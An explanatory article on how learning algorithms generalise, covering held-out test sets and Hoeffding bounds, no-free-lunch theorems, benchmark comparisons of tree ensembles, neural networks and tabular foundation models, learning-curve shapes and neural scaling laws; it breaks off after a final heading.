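# How well learning algorithms generalise on common problems, and why theoretical bounds fall short

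## What generalisation is and how it is measured

Machine learning is the practice of building prediction rules from examples instead of writing them by hand. A learning algorithm takes examples with known answers and returns a rule, called a model, that predicts answers for new cases. The model generalises when its success on the examples carries over to the new cases. Large neural networks generalise well on many common tasks, but the classical theory of learning does not explain why. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in its chapter *Generalization in Classification*, calls the standard complexity measures "powerless (as straightforwardly applied)" to explain why deep networks generalise.

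To build a spam filter, someone collects 1,000 emails and marks each one as spam or harmless. A program turns every email into a short list of features, such as whether it contains a link, whether the sender is unknown and whether it mentions money. The learning algorithm then searches a family of rules, for instance those that give each feature a weight and label an email spam when the total passes a threshold, and returns one that makes few mistakes on the 1,000 emails. Image classifiers work the same way, with pixels as features. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an early case, the Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It read a picture of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors, computed a weighted sum, sorted the picture into one of two classes by the sign of the sum, and corrected its weights after each mistake.

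High accuracy on the 1,000 training emails is weak evidence that a program will classify new emails correctly. A program that only stores each email with its label makes no mistakes on those 1,000, but it has no basis for labelling an email it hasn't stored.

### The quantities and their symbols

We write f for the model, n for the number of training examples and m for the number of test examples. For classification, error means the share of wrong answers.

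- Training error, R_train(f), is the error rate of f on the n examples that the algorithm learned from.
- Test error, R_test(f), is the error rate of f on m examples that the researcher kept aside from training.
- Population error, R(f), is the error rate f would have on all data from the source of the training examples. Many authors call it risk. Nobody can observe it directly.
- The generalisation gap is R(f) − R_train(f). In practice researchers estimate it by R_test(f) − R_train(f).

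If the spam filter errs on 2% of its training emails and 7% of its test emails, the estimated gap is 5 percentage points. A small gap alone does not make a filter good, because one that labels every email by coin toss errs on about 50% of both sets and has a gap near zero. Users care about R(f), which equals the training error plus the gap, so a good model needs both to be small.

### Why a held-out test set works

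Nearly all of the theory and the ordinary use of test sets assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one comes separately from the same source. Examples are not identically distributed if the source changes over time, as when spammers change their wording after the emails are collected. They are not independent if they carry information about each other. For example, if one advertising campaign sent forty near-identical messages and thirty of them ended up in the training set, the other ten would be a poor test of generalisation.

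Even with i.i.d. data, the training error tends to understate the population error, because the algorithm chose the model for doing well on the training examples. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye. Similarly, if 1,024 filters each classify ten emails by tossing coins, any one filter has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. That filter would have a training error of zero and a population error of 50%.

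Test examples escape this problem if the model is already fixed when they come into play. Each test email is then like one toss of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with probability R(f), and the test error is the share of such tosses among m. Estimating population error becomes the same task as estimating an average in a large population from a random sample. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the sample average can stray:

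P( |R_test(f) − R(f)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2m), so halving t requires four times as many examples. With m = 10,000 test examples, t is √(3.689 / 20,000), or 0.0136, which means the test error lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the population error, with 95% confidence. The margin is 4.3 points with 1,000 examples and 13.6 points with 100.

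Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size and any error rate, so it is conservative. The test error varies less when errors are rare. With a population error of 5% and 10,000 test examples, two standard deviations of the test error are about 0.44 percentage points.

The formula contains nothing about the model, so the interval is as wide for a rule with three weights as for a network with billions, however the algorithm arrived at the rule. This largely explains why holding data back became standard in the field. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the split into training and test data as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

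The guarantee has two conditions, and both fail often enough to matter:

- The test set played no part in choosing the model. A researcher who tries several models on one test set and keeps the best has begun to select archers again, and repeated use of one public test set by a whole field raises the same worry on a larger scale.
- Future data come from the same source as the test data. A filter tested on the mail of one company has a known error rate for that company's mail in that period. The interval gives no information about another company, or about next year.

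### Measuring, bounding and explaining

Discussions of generalisation often run together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

A fresh test set measures a model's error to within the margin above. The measurement is available only after training, applies only to that model, and does not explain why the model has that error.

To limit how large the error can be given only the training data, we need a bound, which is a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, R(f) exceeds R_train(f) by no more than some amount. Hoeffding's inequality cannot supply it directly, because the algorithm used the training set to choose f. Dive into Deep Learning describes the classical remedy, which is to prove that training error and population error are close for every model in the family at once, so the guarantee holds whichever model the algorithm chooses. The resulting bound includes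 a term for the family's capacity, roughly how many different labellings of data it can fit, and this term can be enormous for large networks.

An explanation of why the error is small has to identify which properties of the algorithm and the data make them work well together, and ideally it predicts when they would stop doing so. A bound may be true and tight without providing such an explanation. For example, adding 1.4 points to the test error could give a good bound on population error, but would not show why that error is small.

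### Neural networks, overparameterisation and interpolation

A neural network is a model made of layers. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the results on. The weights are the network's parameters, and training means finding values for them, starting from random ones. The program runs a small batch of training examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gave the right answers low probability. Training uses this loss rather than the count of mistakes because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged. The program then uses calculus to find the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new w = old w − η × gradient, where η, the learning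 rate, sets the step size. It repeats this with further batches, often many thousands of times. This method is called stochastic gradient descent because each step uses a random part of the data. Hardt and Recht point out that Rosenblatt's Perceptron was already an instance of it.

Networks trained in this way are commonly overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples. Such a model can often interpolate, or fit the training set perfectly, wrong labels included. Hardt and Recht report a network with 1,649,402 parameters trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. With random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, two common safeguards against overfitting, test accuracy rose to 89.05% and training accuracy stayed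 at 100%.

The network without safeguards has a training error of zero and a test error of 14.25%, so its whole error is generalisation gap. The CIFAR-10 test set holds 10,000 images, and the Hoeffding interval puts the population error between about 12.9% and 15.6% if the two conditions hold. Random guessing among the ten classes would give an error of 90%, so the test result is enough to show that the network generalises. But the training error doesn't distinguish the network from a stored list of the 50,000 training answers, which would also have zero training error. The network has 33 parameters for every training image, so its parameter count gives no reason to expect it to do better than such a list.

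### No free lunch

There is a more basic reason why the training data alone cannot settle the matter. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed that, loosely speaking, given any two algorithms, each has the lower error on unseen cases for "as many" problems as the other. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version small enough to check by hand that also applies to the spam filter.

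In a simple example, each email has three yes/no features: whether it contains a link, whether the sender is unknown, and whether it mentions money. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible emails. The training set contains six of them, and in these six an email is spam exactly when its sender is unknown. The two missing emails both have a link and an unknown sender, and differ only in whether they mention money. The six known labels don't determine the other two, so there are four possible ways to label the missing emails. The table gives the error rate on these two emails for three learners, all of which label the six training emails correctly.

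| True answers for the two unseen emails | Learner follows the pattern: spam, spam | Learner reverses it: harmless, harmless | Learner mixes: spam, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| spam, spam | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| spam, harmless | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| harmless, spam | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| harmless, harmless | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The fourth possible learner, which answers "harmless, spam", also averages 1/2. The same count works for any labeling of the six training emails, so every learner averages 1/2 over all 256 possible labelings of the eight emails. A learner that follows the pattern in the training emails therefore does no better on average than one that reverses it.

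The theorem concerns only error on unseen inputs. Population error, as defined above, also counts inputs that occurred in training. If all eight emails are equally common, each learner in the table has an average population error of 1/8, because it reproduces the six answers it was given. For photographs or long texts, memorised answers reduce population error only slightly, since exact repeats are rare.

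The result depends on averaging over all labelings with equal weight, which assumes that the six known answers carry no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible. They keep a weaker claim, which needs no average, that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly on some problem on which another algorithm does well. Any such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule that fits the data to another that fits equally well. The first learner in the table is biased towards simple patterns that continue, so it succeeds where such patterns occur.

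In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert calls the uniform average over problems a tool, not a claim about the world. He derives from the same mathematics that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. He complains that people rarely state the assumption that would justify their favourite method.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) propose such an assumption and give evidence for it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They measure structure by compressibility, meaning the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the data. Among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of tabular and image data sets. On most of the sets, the encoded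 labels and the network together came to well under the length of a plain list of labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were uniformly random. They also arranged the columns of tables as pixels and fed them to networks designed for photographs, which still predicted well although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. They argue that real data sets from different fields share a kind of simplicity, and that neural networks are biased towards it.

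This is a good reply to anyone who cites the theorems to show that every task needs its own specially built algorithm. It is a weaker reply to Wolpert, who had already written that earlier work along these lines assumes a particular distribution over problems and does not refute the theorem. Goldblum and colleagues at least test their assumption on data. But people collected those data sets for machine learning, probably in part because the answers looked predictable, so the result may not extend to problems nobody thought worth collecting data on. Wolpert also argues that knowing real search problems are far from uniformly random is not enough to choose a search algorithm, and the same is true of learning algorithms. Choosing one requires running the algorithms on many real data sets and counting the errors.

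## How algorithms compare across many data sets

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no algorithm is best on every conceivable problem, but one could still be best on the data people collect. Researchers have tested this by running many algorithms on many data sets. The largest comparisons use tables, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan application, and each column is a feature. Public repositories hold thousands of tables with a column to predict, and most algorithms can train on a small one in seconds or minutes.

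In a typical comparison, all the algorithms get the same training and test rows from each table. Most algorithms have settings that the user chooses before training, such as the number of trees or the learning rate. Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the one that does best on validation rows, which are training rows set aside for this choice. A gap of two percentage points may be large on one table and trivial on another, so researchers often rank the algorithms on each table, or rescale the scores so that the best algorithm gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

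### Trees, forests and foundation models

A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests, each on a single column, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds 30,000. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random resample of the rows and with a random choice of columns at each test. Boosting trains trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs for boosting.

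A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its makers train once on many tables and then distribute. The user gives it the labelled rows of a new table together with the rows to predict, and it returns predictions without changing its weights. *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table* (Ma, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) describes the training procedure most of these models share. The makers take or generate a table, pick one column as the answer and some others as features, and train the network to predict hidden answers from labelled examples. They repeat this with other columns and other tables. TabPFN, the model that appears in most comparisons, learned from millions of artificial tables.

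### What complexity adds

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, measured how much accuracy a rule loses if it uses only one column. His program, 1R, builds one rule for each column and keeps the one with the fewest training errors. He compared it with C4, which builds full decision trees, on 16 data sets of 47 to 8,124 examples. For each set he made 25 random splits, trained on two thirds of the examples, tested on the rest and averaged the results.

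Across the 16 data sets in Holte's study, 1R averaged 80.2% accuracy and C4 averaged 85.9%. Always guessing the most common class would give 60.0%, so 1R, which uses a single column, achieved most of the full trees' improvement over that baseline. Two sets account for much of the remaining gap. On a chess endgame set, 1R reached 67.6% and C4 99.2%, and on a soybean set they reached 81.0% and 97.5%. The average gap on the other 14 sets was 3.1 points.

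*In Defense of C4.5*, a reply to Holte, argues that the difference is small in absolute terms but still significant. The error rates support this. On the 14 sets, the one-column rules made about 19 errors per hundred cases and the trees about 16, so the rules made about a fifth more mistakes. But on two of the sets, few published learning systems had beaten the most-common-class guess by more than two points, which leaves little room for a better algorithm to score higher.

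Simple methods still do well in much larger collections. McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, ran 19 algorithms on 176 classification tables. They counted an algorithm as high-performing on a table if its rescaled accuracy was at least 0.99. Boosted trees, neural networks and older baselines (including linear models, single trees and random forests) each had a high-performing member on a roughly similar number of tables, with boosted trees slightly ahead. With a threshold of 0.9999, boosted trees were the only high-performing family on most tables, but such a small lead would rarely matter to a user.

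### Trees against neural networks

In 2014 Manuel Fernández-Delgado and colleagues published a comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 data sets, in which random forests did best on average. Critics later objected that the team had scored the classifiers on the same data it used to choose their settings, which can make the scores too high.

By the 2020s neural networks dominated work on images and text, and many researchers claimed that new network designs had caught up on tables too. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tested these claims in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, using 45 data sets with at most 10,000 training rows in the main experiment. They tried about 400 settings per algorithm on each data set, which took roughly 20,000 hours of computing. The three tree methods outperformed the four networks at every level of tuning, from the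 default settings to the full search. To keep the tasks comparable, the researchers had removed missing values, balanced the classes and dropped tables on which a linear model did nearly as well as the others. The result therefore applies to mid-sized, cleaned tables that are not too easy.

McElfresh and colleagues allowed messier data and a wider range of sizes but tried at most 30 settings per algorithm. On the 98 tables where nearly all the algorithms finished, CatBoost had the best average rescaled accuracy, 0.87, against 0.76 for the best conventional neural network and 0.51 for a linear model. But CatBoost's average rank was only about 5 out of 19, and nearly every algorithm came first on at least one table and last on another. On about a third of all the tables, lightly tuning CatBoost improved the result at least as much as choosing the better family, trees or networks, at default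 settings. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that the debate over trees and networks has received too much emphasis, and advise users to try simple baselines first and then a lightly tuned CatBoost.

The order also depends on how much computing each algorithm gets. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 tables, trying 201 settings for most of the models. With ordinary tuning, CatBoost ranked first. When each algorithm combined the predictions of several differently tuned copies of itself, a step called ensembling, the top three were TabM and RealMLP, both neural networks, and the boosting program LightGBM. A combination of all the models did better than any single one, so the models must make partly different mistakes.

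### Foundation models on small tables

McElfresh and colleagues had included an early version of TabPFN, which could handle only about 3,000 training rows, so they gave it a random sample of that size from larger tables. It still came second to CatBoost in average rank, and it came first on the 57 tables with at most 1,250 rows. Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a second version in *Nature* in 2025, for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Erickson and colleagues found that it beat the other algorithms by a large margin on the 33 TabArena tables within those limits. With tuning and ensembling, it also beat AutoGluon, a program that automatically combines many algorithms, when AutoGluon had four hours to train on each table.

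Practice on one table can help a network make predictions on others, even when their columns measure things it never met in training. Ma and colleagues pre-trained a network on a single real table about colleges, with 7,063 rows and 45 columns. On 107 other tables, it closely matched a random forest with default settings. A network that had seen only images of handwritten digits, laid out as a table of pixels, could predict house prices in California from examples. The number of columns in the pre-training table mattered much more than the number of rows, because each choice of answer column and feature columns creates a new practice task. With only five such tasks, the network did barely better than chance on new tables.

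This fits Goldblum and colleagues' argument that data from different fields share some structure. But matching a default random forest is a modest standard, and the strongest foundation models train on far more tables.

### Whether one algorithm is best

Fifty-one tables are few for deciding between algorithms that each win on some of them. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, chose quantity instead. They collected 8,558 data sets from three public sources, OpenML, Kaggle and UCI, and filtered them mostly by automatic rules:

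- A language model read the descriptions and kept tabular classification and regression tasks with an identifiable column to predict, which left 5,440.
- Limits on size (5 to 2,000 columns and 100 to 2 million rows) left 5,012.
- Removing duplicates, which they recognised by column names, dimensions and the distribution of the answers, left 3,847.
- They kept a table only if at least one of four models scored between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, to exclude tasks that were too easy or hopeless. This left 3,030.

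TabPFN could run on 1,815 of these. The best model was a boosted tree on 31.6% of them, a neural network on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%.

All models ran with default or standard settings, so these shares reflect performance without tuning, and other studies found that tuning matters a great deal. Jiang and colleagues also took the best test score within each family, which gave the boosted trees and the networks more chances to come first, because each had several members and TabPFN had one. By average rank, TabPFN was ahead of the boosted trees, and the boosted trees were ahead of the networks.

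Each table also had only one split, with 80% of rows for training. A table of 1,000 rows leaves 200 for testing, and the Hoeffding margin for an error rate measured on 200 rows is 9.6 percentage points. Chance differences between two models tested on the same rows are smaller than that, but some of the first places are probably still luck. If all of them were luck and the families had equal chances, each family's share would also be close to a third.

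With fewer tables, chance affects the overall ranking too. Suppose algorithm A beats algorithm B on 55% of all tables. In a random sample of 50 tables, B will win more often than A about one time in five. In a sample of 1,815, this would almost never happen. When Jiang and colleagues drew random subsets of their collection, some networks or boosted trees occasionally ranked first in subsets of fewer than 50 tables, although TabPFN was best on average over the whole collection. Chance probably explains part of the disagreement among earlier papers, several of which used about ten data sets.

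Restricting the comparison to one field does not produce a clear winner either. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 94 biomedical tables, from health records to gene activity. At least one foundation model was among the top five on 88 tables, compared with 57 for tree-based methods, 48 for neural networks and 41 for classical baselines. The best average rank was 8.0 out of 21. The ten best-ranked models included foundation models, networks and boosted trees, and statistical tests found no significant difference between any two of them. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, had an average rescaled score of 0.760, almost the same as LightGBM's 0.761.

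When accuracy is this close, the choice of algorithm can depend on speed. In the same study, the foundation models typically took between 21 and 76 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, while the three boosting programs took less than a tenth of a second.

### Predicting the winner from the table

If no algorithm is best on every tabular data set, it would help to know in advance which one suits a given data set. Jiang and colleagues compared the data sets on which each family of algorithms performed best.

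| Best model on the table | Average number of rows | Average share of categorical columns | Average skewness of columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted tree | 6,144 | 44% | 0.796 |
| Neural network | 8,260 | 57% | 0.645 |
| TabPFN | 2,773 | 37% | 0.625 |

On average in OmniTabBench, TabPFN came first on smaller tables, and neural networks came first on larger tables with many categorical columns, which hold labels, such as job titles, instead of quantities. Boosted trees came first on average on tables with more skewed columns, in which a few values lie far out on one side, as incomes do. McElfresh and colleagues also found that boosted trees do better on skewed and otherwise irregular data. Contrary to OmniTabBench's result on size, they found that boosted trees improve relative to neural networks as tables grow, but their tables had up to about a million rows, whereas the 1,815 tables in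 OmniTabBench had to be small enough for TabPFN.

Differences between averages may still be of little use for choosing a model for a particular table. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) computed hundreds of properties for each of the 51 TabArena tables and looked for any that tracked the gap between model families. For neural networks against trees, no property still tracked the gap after they corrected for the number tested. They also used the properties to predict the better family for a table left out of the analysis, but did not do meaningfully better than always naming the family that wins more often. They note that 51 tables may be too few to reveal a stable pattern. The advice from the larger studies may therefore be right on average, but nobody has shown that following it beats trying two or three algorithms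 and comparing them on validation rows.

Such correlations also don't show why an algorithm does well, since large tables differ from small ones in many other ways. To look for causes, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the tables and measured how the gap between trees and networks changed. In one experiment they smoothed the training answers, so that similar cases received similar answers. The trees became much less accurate, but the networks' accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the real answers jump sharply between similar cases, and that trees can learn these jumps but the networks had not been learning them. The researchers also found that many columns carry almost no information, and that such columns harm simple networks more than trees. These experiments identify inductive biases that fit the tables in the study, which a ranking alone could not do, however many tables it covered.

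### Whether public tables resemble real problems

An average over many data sets applies to other problems only if they are similar to those in the collection. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, images stored as tables, artificial data and tables that nobody had published for a real prediction task. By their count, only 13 of McElfresh and colleagues' 196 data sets and 12 of Grinsztajn and colleagues' 47 passed. Some of the criteria, such as the licence and the number of rows, have nothing to do with how realistic a data set is, so these figures overstate the problem. They still raise doubts about OmniTabBench, which used a language model and fixed rules to screen thousands of tables instead of inspecting them by hand.

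TabArena covers only tasks that suit a random split. *Beyond IID* (2026) describes a successor, BeyondArena, with 142 tables chosen by hand from 1,128, some of which need other splits. A bank can test a model on a random sample of transactions if it wants to find past fraud, but to stop future fraud it should test on transactions later than the training data. A model meant for new hospitals needs a grouped split, which puts all the rows from each hospital in either the training data or the test data. When the researchers used random splits on two grouped tables, the ranking of the models changed substantially.

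Foundation models were significantly better than all the other models on half of the 142 tables, and at least matched the best of them on a further 20%. They were clearly worse on 42 tables. The foundation models were not tuned, while the boosted trees and neural networks were tuned and ensembled. Several of the researchers develop TabPFN or competing models, and some work at Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, so the unfavourable results for foundation models are more persuasive than the favourable ones.

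A smaller study, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), tested foundation models on three tables where the test data come from a different source than the training data. Every model scored lower on the shifted data, by between 0.003 and 0.060. As with older models, performance on ordinary test data was related to performance on shifted data.

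In BeyondArena, only two properties of a table, grouped splits and more than 100,000 training rows, significantly predicted a poor rank for the best foundation model. Time-ordered tables also seemed to be a weakness, but over half of them were very large, and the effect disappeared after controlling for size. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3, the foundation models in BeyondArena that could run on more than 100,000 rows, were far behind boosted trees and ordinary neural networks on tables of that size. Newer versions may change these results, and *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) already cites a technical report on TabPFN-3.5.

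## How error falls as training data grow

A learning curve plots an algorithm's test error against the number of training examples, n. It shows how the algorithm does with more data, which a comparison at one training size cannot. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who described in 1885 how the number of repetitions a person needs to memorise a list of syllables depends on the list's length. In machine learning, the curve measures performance on new examples instead of memorised ones. It also differs from a training curve, which follows one model as it trains on a fixed set of data.

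Because a single training set can be unlucky, the learning curve is defined as an average. If A(S) is the model that algorithm A returns for training set S, then

C(n) = the average of R(A(S)) over all training sets S of n examples.

To estimate how error falls as training data grow, researchers draw several training sets of each size, train on each one, measure the error on held-out data and average the results by size.

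A learning curve is well-behaved if it is monotone, meaning that the error never rises as the training set grows, and convex, meaning that each further example helps no more than the one before. If the error falls from 30% to 20% over the first 1,000 examples and to 15% over the next 1,000, the curve is well-behaved so far. If the error instead falls from 30% to 28% and then to 15% over the same intervals, the curve is monotone but not convex. Many methods for estimating how much data a project needs assume both properties.

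### Curves on hundreds of tables

Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) built *LCDB 1.0*, the first large database of learning curves, for 20 classification algorithms. They started each curve at 16 examples, increased the size by a factor of about 1.4 at each step, and averaged over 25 splits of the data. To check whether error rose with more data, they looked for the largest rise between neighbouring sizes. Large rises were uncommon, and much less common when they ignored sizes below 256. They concluded that "the large majority of learning curves is, largely, well-behaved".

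In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) thought this was premature, although Mohr and Viering had also worked on the first database. Error can rise substantially over many small steps without a large jump between neighbouring training sizes, and the first analysis did not test how many curves had a rise too big to be chance. The new database covers 32 algorithms and 265 data sets, with four times as many training sizes, each about 9% larger than the last. Every algorithm ran at its default settings, and the computation took 800,000 processor hours.

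Their test for a rise compares all pairs of sizes on a curve and picks the pair with the largest increase in error. A t-test then checks whether the increase is consistent across the 25 splits. The largest of many differences often looks significant by chance, so the researchers divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs. A curve with 50 sizes, from 16 to about 1,100 examples, has 1,225 pairs, so the rise counts only if its p-value is below 0.00004. The test for convexity compares triples of sizes and is stricter, because 50 sizes give 19,600 triples.

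Even so, 14.9% of the curves on the 72 most carefully chosen data sets were ill-behaved, and 15.4% on all 265. An earlier version of the study, without four newer algorithms, put the share at about 14%. A slightly less cautious correction for multiple comparisons raises it to 19%. The algorithms differ enormously, as these shares for all 265 data sets show:

| Algorithm | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
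| Single decision tree | 1.5% |
| CatBoost | 1.5% |
| TabPFN (210 smaller data sets only) | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| RealMLP | 5.3% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |
| TabNet | 74.3% |

The multilayer perceptron is a plain neural network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and TabNet is a more elaborate network for tabular data.

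The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Mohr and colleagues measured how large the violations were, while Yan and colleagues counted how many were statistically significant. On the older curves, the new test classifies only 8.1% as ill-behaved, not far above the 5% that chance could produce in the worst case. Most curves fall steadily, and more data is unlikely to hurt boosted trees or a random forest. That is much less safe to assume for an untuned neural network or a discriminant analysis. Tuning might remove many of the violations, but nobody has yet repeated the count with tuned settings.

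Even well-behaved curves can cross, so the best algorithm on a small sample may not be the best on a large one. Mohr and colleagues found that gradient boosting and random forests often do worse than other algorithms on small training sets but better on large ones. Such crossings can mislead search procedures that save time by training every candidate on a little data and dropping the worst. Yan and colleagues tried one of these procedures on five algorithms whose curves often cross. When it started with 16 examples, it chose neither the best nor the second-best algorithm in about 80% of cases. Starting with 59 examples helped considerably.

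### Three ways to be ill-behaved

Peaking means that the error rises and then falls again. The clearest case is linear discriminant analysis, which had a peak on 37.5% of the 72 chosen data sets. It computes the weights for each class as w = Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the average of the class and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the features vary together. When the number of examples, n, is close to the number of features, d, the estimated Σ has some eigenvalues near zero because the sample hardly varies in some directions. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, explain that inverting the matrix magnifies small errors in these eigenvalues. With more data the estimates settle and the error falls again. A data set with 60 features should therefore have its peak at about 60 examples, and the peaks in the database do lie close to n = d. The 37.5% figure is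 probably too low, because the curves start at 16 examples and could miss peaks in the roughly 15% of these data sets that have fewer than 16 features. A similar peak can occur when the data stay fixed and the model grows, which is called double descent.

Rescaling the features does not help discriminant analysis, because multiplying a feature by ten divides its weight by ten and leaves the predictions unchanged. Rescaling does help the multilayer perceptron, whose share of ill-behaved curves on the 72 data sets falls from 29.2% to 6.9% when every feature has mean zero and the same spread. Many of the perceptron's peaks were a software artefact. The program trains on batches of fixed size, and at some training-set sizes the last batch contains only one or a few examples, which disrupts training. With batches of 200, for instance, a training set of 401 leaves a final batch of one.

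Dipping means that the error rises and does not recover. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a spam filter looks only at the number of links in an email. Spam always has exactly one link, while 90% of harmless emails have none and 10% are newsletters with 100 links. The filter averages the number of links in each class and assigns a new email to the class with the nearer average.

- If the training set happens to contain no newsletter, the harmless average is 0 and the spam average is 1. The filter misjudges only the newsletters, for an error of 5%.
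- With plenty of data, the harmless average is 10. An email without links is now closer to the spam average, so the filter misjudges 90% of harmless mail and its error is 45%.

With one training email per class, the expected error is 9%. It rises to 31% with ten per class and almost 45% with fifty, because a training set without newsletters becomes less likely. Loog and Viering identify two conditions for dipping, and this filter meets both. No rule in its family is perfect, and the algorithm optimises something other than the error rate, in this case the distance to an average.

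Real cases are harder to explain. Random forests and similar ensembles are among the best-behaved algorithms in the database, but their curves dip severely on one data set of endgame positions from the board game dou shou qi, and the researchers don't know why. A curve that ends in a dip might also recover with more training data.

The last type is sudden improvement, where the error stays high and then drops sharply. Such a curve may be monotone, but it is not convex. Yan and colleagues identified several examples for the multilayer perceptron by eye, and all disappeared when the features were rescaled. Sudden drops also seem to account for most of TabNet's violations. Its default settings probably suit large data sets, since it does poorly on small ones and well on large ones.

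### Power laws for large networks

For large networks, researchers usually describe the curve with a power law that levels off at a floor:

L(n) = L₀ + a·n^(−b)

Here L is the error or the loss, L₀ is the part that no amount of data removes, and a·n^(−b) is the reducible part. The exponent b sets how fast the reducible part shrinks. Ten times the data multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−b), which leaves 79% of it at b = 0.1 and 32% at b = 0.5. Halving it takes 1,024 times the data at b = 0.1 and four times the data at b = 0.5.

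Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that error falls as a power law in the amount of training data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Most of the exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, so ten times the data left between 85% and 45% of the reducible error. Better network designs lowered error at every data size but hardly changed the exponent. A better design therefore had the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, while the task seemed to determine how quickly error fell as data grew.

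Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended this to larger language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They fitted a power law relating loss to the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.095 and no floor, although they noted that the loss must level off eventually. They concluded that most extra computing power should go into larger models, with only a modest increase in data.

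Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and fitted

L(P, n) = 1.69 + 406.4/P^0.34 + 410.7/n^0.28

where P is the number of parameters and n the number of training tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99, so a shortage of data accounts for most of the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, at about the same computing cost. The formula gives it 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on most tests.

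The formula's constants later needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from a published plot and fitted the formula again. They got a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37, and found the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow. With the new exponent, ten times as much data reduces the data term to 43% of its previous value, rather than 52%. The new fit still supported increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, but it showed that a formula can fit the data well even when its constants are poorly determined. Margaret Li and colleagues surveyed more than 50 scaling studies in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit.

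Scaling studies also measure far fewer training sizes than LCDB does, as Yan and colleagues point out, so they could miss a peak between two sizes. And the laws describe the loss on text like the training text, which may not be what a user cares about. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Jacob Springer and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, after further training to follow instructions. The version first trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard tests than the one first trained on 2.3 trillion, even though the extra data had lowered the original loss. As with the spam filter, the tests measured something other than the quantity that training minimised.

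### Game levels in place of examples

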